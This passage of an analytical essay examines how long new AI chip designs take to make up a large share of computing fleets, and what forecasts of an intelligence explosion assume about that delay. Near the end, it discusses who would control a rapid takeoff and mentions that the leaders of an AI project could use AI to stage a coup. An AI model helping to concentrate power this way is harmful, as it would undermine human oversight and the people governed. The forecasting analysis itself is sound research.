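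Jalapeño also makes more sense where electricity is scarce. In OpenAI's tests on three language models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell systems. But a Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and a Blackwell at 1,200 or 1,400, so each Jalapeño did between about 25% less and 10% more work than a Blackwell. Replacing Blackwells with Jalapeños would therefore help an owner short of power a lot but an owner short of chips hardly at all.

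Electricity may be becoming scarcer than chips. Lorica's *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (2026), a September interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, covered why power was becoming the bottleneck for data centres. If power becomes the bottleneck, owners will replace chips sooner, and new chips will make up most of a full site earlier. The pace will still depend on how many new chips owners can buy.

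### Sending most new chips to one developer

A developer can shorten its own turnover delay by buying more than its usual share of new chips. Suppose it owns 10% of the world's AI computing power, the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year and no chips retire. A new design then doubles the computing power of each new chip. The table shows how long the new chips take to supply half of each fleet's computing power.

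| Share of new chips the developer buys | Developer's fleet | Everyone else's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 5 months |
| 25% | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 50% | 5 weeks | 8 months |

The world's total computing power is the same in every row. But the chip-technology loop depends on the chips that run the AI doing chip research, and one developer could use its newest chips for that research first.

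A single training run needs even fewer chips. Nvidia sold about 300,000 Blackwells in the quarter to January 2025, equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, or enough for two and a half sites the size of Colossus 1. If one developer had bought them all, it could have trained a model entirely on Blackwells while Hopper chips still supplied most of the world's AI computing power. Davidson and colleagues also expect new chips to reach the largest training runs sooner if developers devote a bigger share of chips to those runs.

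Other customers would resist because many have their own orders, and Nvidia has reasons not to depend on one buyer. Designing its own chip gives a developer more control, and OpenAI plans to use its chip, Jalapeño, in its computing infrastructure. But OpenAI still has to compete with Nvidia and others for TSMC's wafers and memory.

The advantage also fades. A developer that keeps buying half of all new chips will eventually own close to half of all installed chips, and its fleet will then turn over no faster than anyone else's.

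## What do forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume about the delay?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months. Most forecasters expect better software to start it, partly because better chips take a long time to arrive. Estimates of that wait range from many months to years. Forecasters in 2023 and 2025 expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow more slowly than it has, which made the turnover delay look longer than it is. Forecasters disagree most about whether an explosion would last long enough for better chips to matter.

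### Software first, then chips, then factories

In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues gave a typical lag for each of their three feedback loops. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. Bringing a new chip technology into factories and making a stock of the new chips takes many months. Building new chip factories takes years.

In these forecasts, AI takes over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is also mostly thinking and design, but its tasks are more varied, and AI companies see less of them. Chip production needs robots that can do everything from mining raw materials to running a factory, and robotics has progressed slowly.

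Software would probably improve before hardware even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day. If each model took three months to train, a developer could train about four new models in the year it took the first better chips to reach a data centre.

The paper describes three possible intelligence explosions. Progress might accelerate once AI improves software, only once it also improves chip technology, or only once AI and robots also build the factories. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with the chip-technology loop added and 90% with all three. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

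In these forecasts, an intelligence explosion that needs better chips is less sudden than one that doesn't. If software alone is enough, the explosion can happen within months, before many new chips arrive. Better chips can only speed AI up, but an explosion that depends on them can happen only where software has fallen short, and it has to wait for the chips.

### Would it take 12 months to match the existing stock?

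Davidson and colleagues estimated that chipmakers would need about 12 months to make as many chips of a new design as already exist. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, and they used this as a stand-in for growth in the number of chips. If the stock doubles in 12 months, chipmakers make as many chips in that time as existed at the start.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue has stayed close to that pace. It roughly tripled in the 21 months to October 2026, doubling about every 13 months. But each dollar now buys much more computing power, so the installed base has grown faster than revenue. Epoch AI's latest figure is 2.6-fold growth a year, which doubles the installed base in about nine months.

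A chip that does twice as much work as the old one needs only about five months to supply half of the total.

However, the 12-month estimate leaves out most of the pipeline delay. Davidson and colleagues say that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks. That may be true of the first wafers, but the first chips reach a data centre only about a year after tape-out. A design twice as good as the old one would therefore supply half the world's AI computing power about 17 months after tape-out.

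### A takeoff model with both delays

Davidson had already included both delays in an earlier model, described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model estimated the length of takeoff, defined as the time from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In the simulations, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and the middle 80% of cases ranged from ten months to 12½ years.

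The model follows the largest AI training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including software and hardware research. Both kinds of research then go faster, which raises effective compute further.

Davidson's model delays the effect of a better chip design by one year, an average of the delays for improvements that need a new factory and those that don't. Users can raise the delay to two and a half years, roughly the time needed to build a factory, or lower it to zero for designs that existing production lines can make. One year is close to the pipeline delay for a new design on an existing node. Zero is unrealistic even for such a design, because its wafers still spend months in the factory.

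The model also separates yearly chip production from the installed base. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that when production starts to grow faster, the installed base takes time to reach the same growth rate. In the simulations, this delay slows takeoff only slightly.

Hardware research has a similar lag. Chip quality in the model depends on all the research done so far, so a faster-growing budget adds little at first. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach 10% growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that this may be too slow, because spending could jump instead of rising gradually. AI could cause such a jump. If a year's research normally adds 5% to the total, a tenfold increase from AI would add 50% in the first year.

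The fastest simulated takeoffs, which finish within a year, hardly depend on better chips. The developer gains computing power mostly by using a much larger share of the world's chips for one training run. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a company that buys most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and trains a model with 100 times as much computing power as any before it. With a one-year delay, a chip designed after such a takeoff began would arrive after it had ended.

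### How fast forecasters expected the stock to grow

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027, about 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from more of them. The leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year because its share of the total also rises. In the forecast, these rates stay constant, so chips don't improve faster as AI takes over more research.

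The table compares the growth rates behind three forecasts with the latest measurement. The last column assumes that no chips are retired and that buyers switch to the new design as soon as it goes on sale.

| Source of the growth rate | Yearly growth of the stock | Time to double | Time until a design twice as good supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, early in the acceleration | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 11 months |
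| Davidson and colleagues, from Nvidia's revenue | 2-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| AI 2027 | 2.25-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's measurement, November 2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 5 months |

The first row combines two of Davidson's assumptions. Spending on chips would double every three years once governments and companies recognised what AI was worth, and the computing power a dollar buys would at first double at the same rate. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending faster than that, by about 70% a year, which doubles it in 16 months. The comparison isn't exact, because Davidson was estimating how fast the whole chip industry could expand, and AI chip production can also grow by taking factory capacity from other products.

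The leading developers have exceeded the forecasts by a wider margin. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's grew about fivefold, compared with the 3.4-fold growth that AI 2027 projected for the leading developer.

Growth of the stock may slow, though. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that companies won't commit huge sums while returns are so uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed almost $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times as large could cost $10 trillion or more. By contrast, *GATE*, which has no pipeline delay, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. If growth of the stock fell to 1.5-fold a year, a design twice as good would need 12 months, instead of five, to supply half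 of the total.

### Models that leave out the chip-technology loop

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the group behind AI 2027, takes the growth of computing power as given. That growth can slow as chip production, investment or energy reaches a limit, but AI never speeds it up by improving chips. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing people at nearly all cognitive tasks within months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls and can't resume without more computing power. Leaving out AI's effect on chips matters most in those cases, because better chips are one way to provide that computing power.

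Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, uses his own judgement to correct for the omission. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI that can do all of a developer's coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%. He raises the three-year figure more mainly because of automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

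Lifland suggests that one year might be enough for better chip designs and improvements to existing factories to make a substantial difference. That looks optimistic for chip designs, because at today's speeds the first chips with a new design would only just be reaching data centres after a year. Improvements to existing factories can arrive sooner, but so far they have been small. A year would be enough only if AI had already sped up manufacturing and testing as well as design.

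Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also concentrate on software. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Davidson. They focus on software because AI is quickly getting better at AI research, and because developers can use an improved system almost immediately, while hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

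"Years" is fair for new factories and process nodes, but somewhat too long for a new design on an existing node. "Almost immediately" also understates the delay for software, since a new model can take three months or more to train, as Chan and colleagues themselves point out.

### Would the explosion last months or years?

The case for treating chips as secondary is strongest if software keeps improving. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all software research and nothing else held it back, starting from estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for software's returns parameter, r. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, software would be roughly 500 times as efficient as today, and progress would be ten times as fast.

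Suppose chip designers finish a design twice as good as the old one on the day this process begins. After 17 months, the new chips have been on sale for about five months, and the world has a third more computing power than it would have had with the old design. That gain is tiny compared with a 500-fold improvement in software.

The chips already in service could also run an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that equals the work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's systems. Still, a developer could have more AI researchers than human ones without waiting for better chips.

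*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed probably couldn't speed itself up much by improving hardware manufacturing. A leading chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes years to build, and office work is only part of the work of building one.

The argument for the importance of chips depends on the possibility that software progress stalls. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would rule out a software explosion. If it did, twenty million AI researchers would have too few chips to test their ideas. The returns parameter for hardware, about 5, is also far above the estimates for software, so the chip-technology loop could keep accelerating after software had run out of easy gains.

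Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a million-fold before reaching physical limits, though only about 100-fold with the current kind of chip. They estimate that software could improve about a trillion-fold. In recent years, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has brought an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, better chips could add two such advances to the four that software could bring.

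The delay matters less the longer the explosion lasts. The new chip design adds a third to the world's computing power after 17 months, about 60% after two years and 85% after three. By then, later designs would be arriving too. Forecasters can reasonably leave out chip technology if they expect the whole explosion to take about a year, but not if they expect it to take three years or more.

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find plausible. In one, neither software nor chip technology can sustain acceleration, and progress speeds up gradually as AI and robots also expand chip production. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, so AI progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before the software gains run out.

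That last scenario depends on how far AI can shorten physical work. Davidson and colleagues argue that physics allows the amount of computing equipment to grow very quickly, because a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day. They admit that general-purpose chips might take longer to make than fly brains. The comparison also doesn't show how quickly a chip factory could process a wafer, and Ord's argument about minimum generation times would still apply even if processing took only weeks.

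### Who would hold power?

Davidson and colleagues expect a longer explosion to spread power more widely, because more companies and countries would control something it needs.

| What the explosion needs | Who would control it | Countries most likely to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing AI chips and of the best algorithms | The United States |
| Software and better chips | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industry | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
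| Software, better chips and many more factories | Chip and algorithm owners, the chip industry, and much of mining, construction and energy | All of these, China, the Gulf states and many others |

A software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, if it pulled far enough ahead. Davidson and colleagues warn that the people running the leading AI project might use AI to carry out a coup. If the explosion also involved building many more factories, the advantage could move to countries that build quickly and have few legal obstacles. Davidson and colleagues suggest this might favour authoritarian governments, which can also make their economies save and invest more.

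Different companies may own the chips and the algorithms. Five large technology companies owned most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rents a whole data centre from xAI. A cloud company could therefore have a lot of influence over a developer even during a short software explosion.

Chip manufacturers would have less influence in the short run, because they can withhold new chips but can't take back the ones they have sold. If a developer's computing power would normally grow 2.6-fold a year and a supplier cuts off new chips completely, the developer has about 21% less computing power after three months than it would have had, and about 62% less after a year. TSMC or ASML could therefore do little to stop an explosion that took a few months, but a developer that needed several years of new chips would need their continued cooperation.
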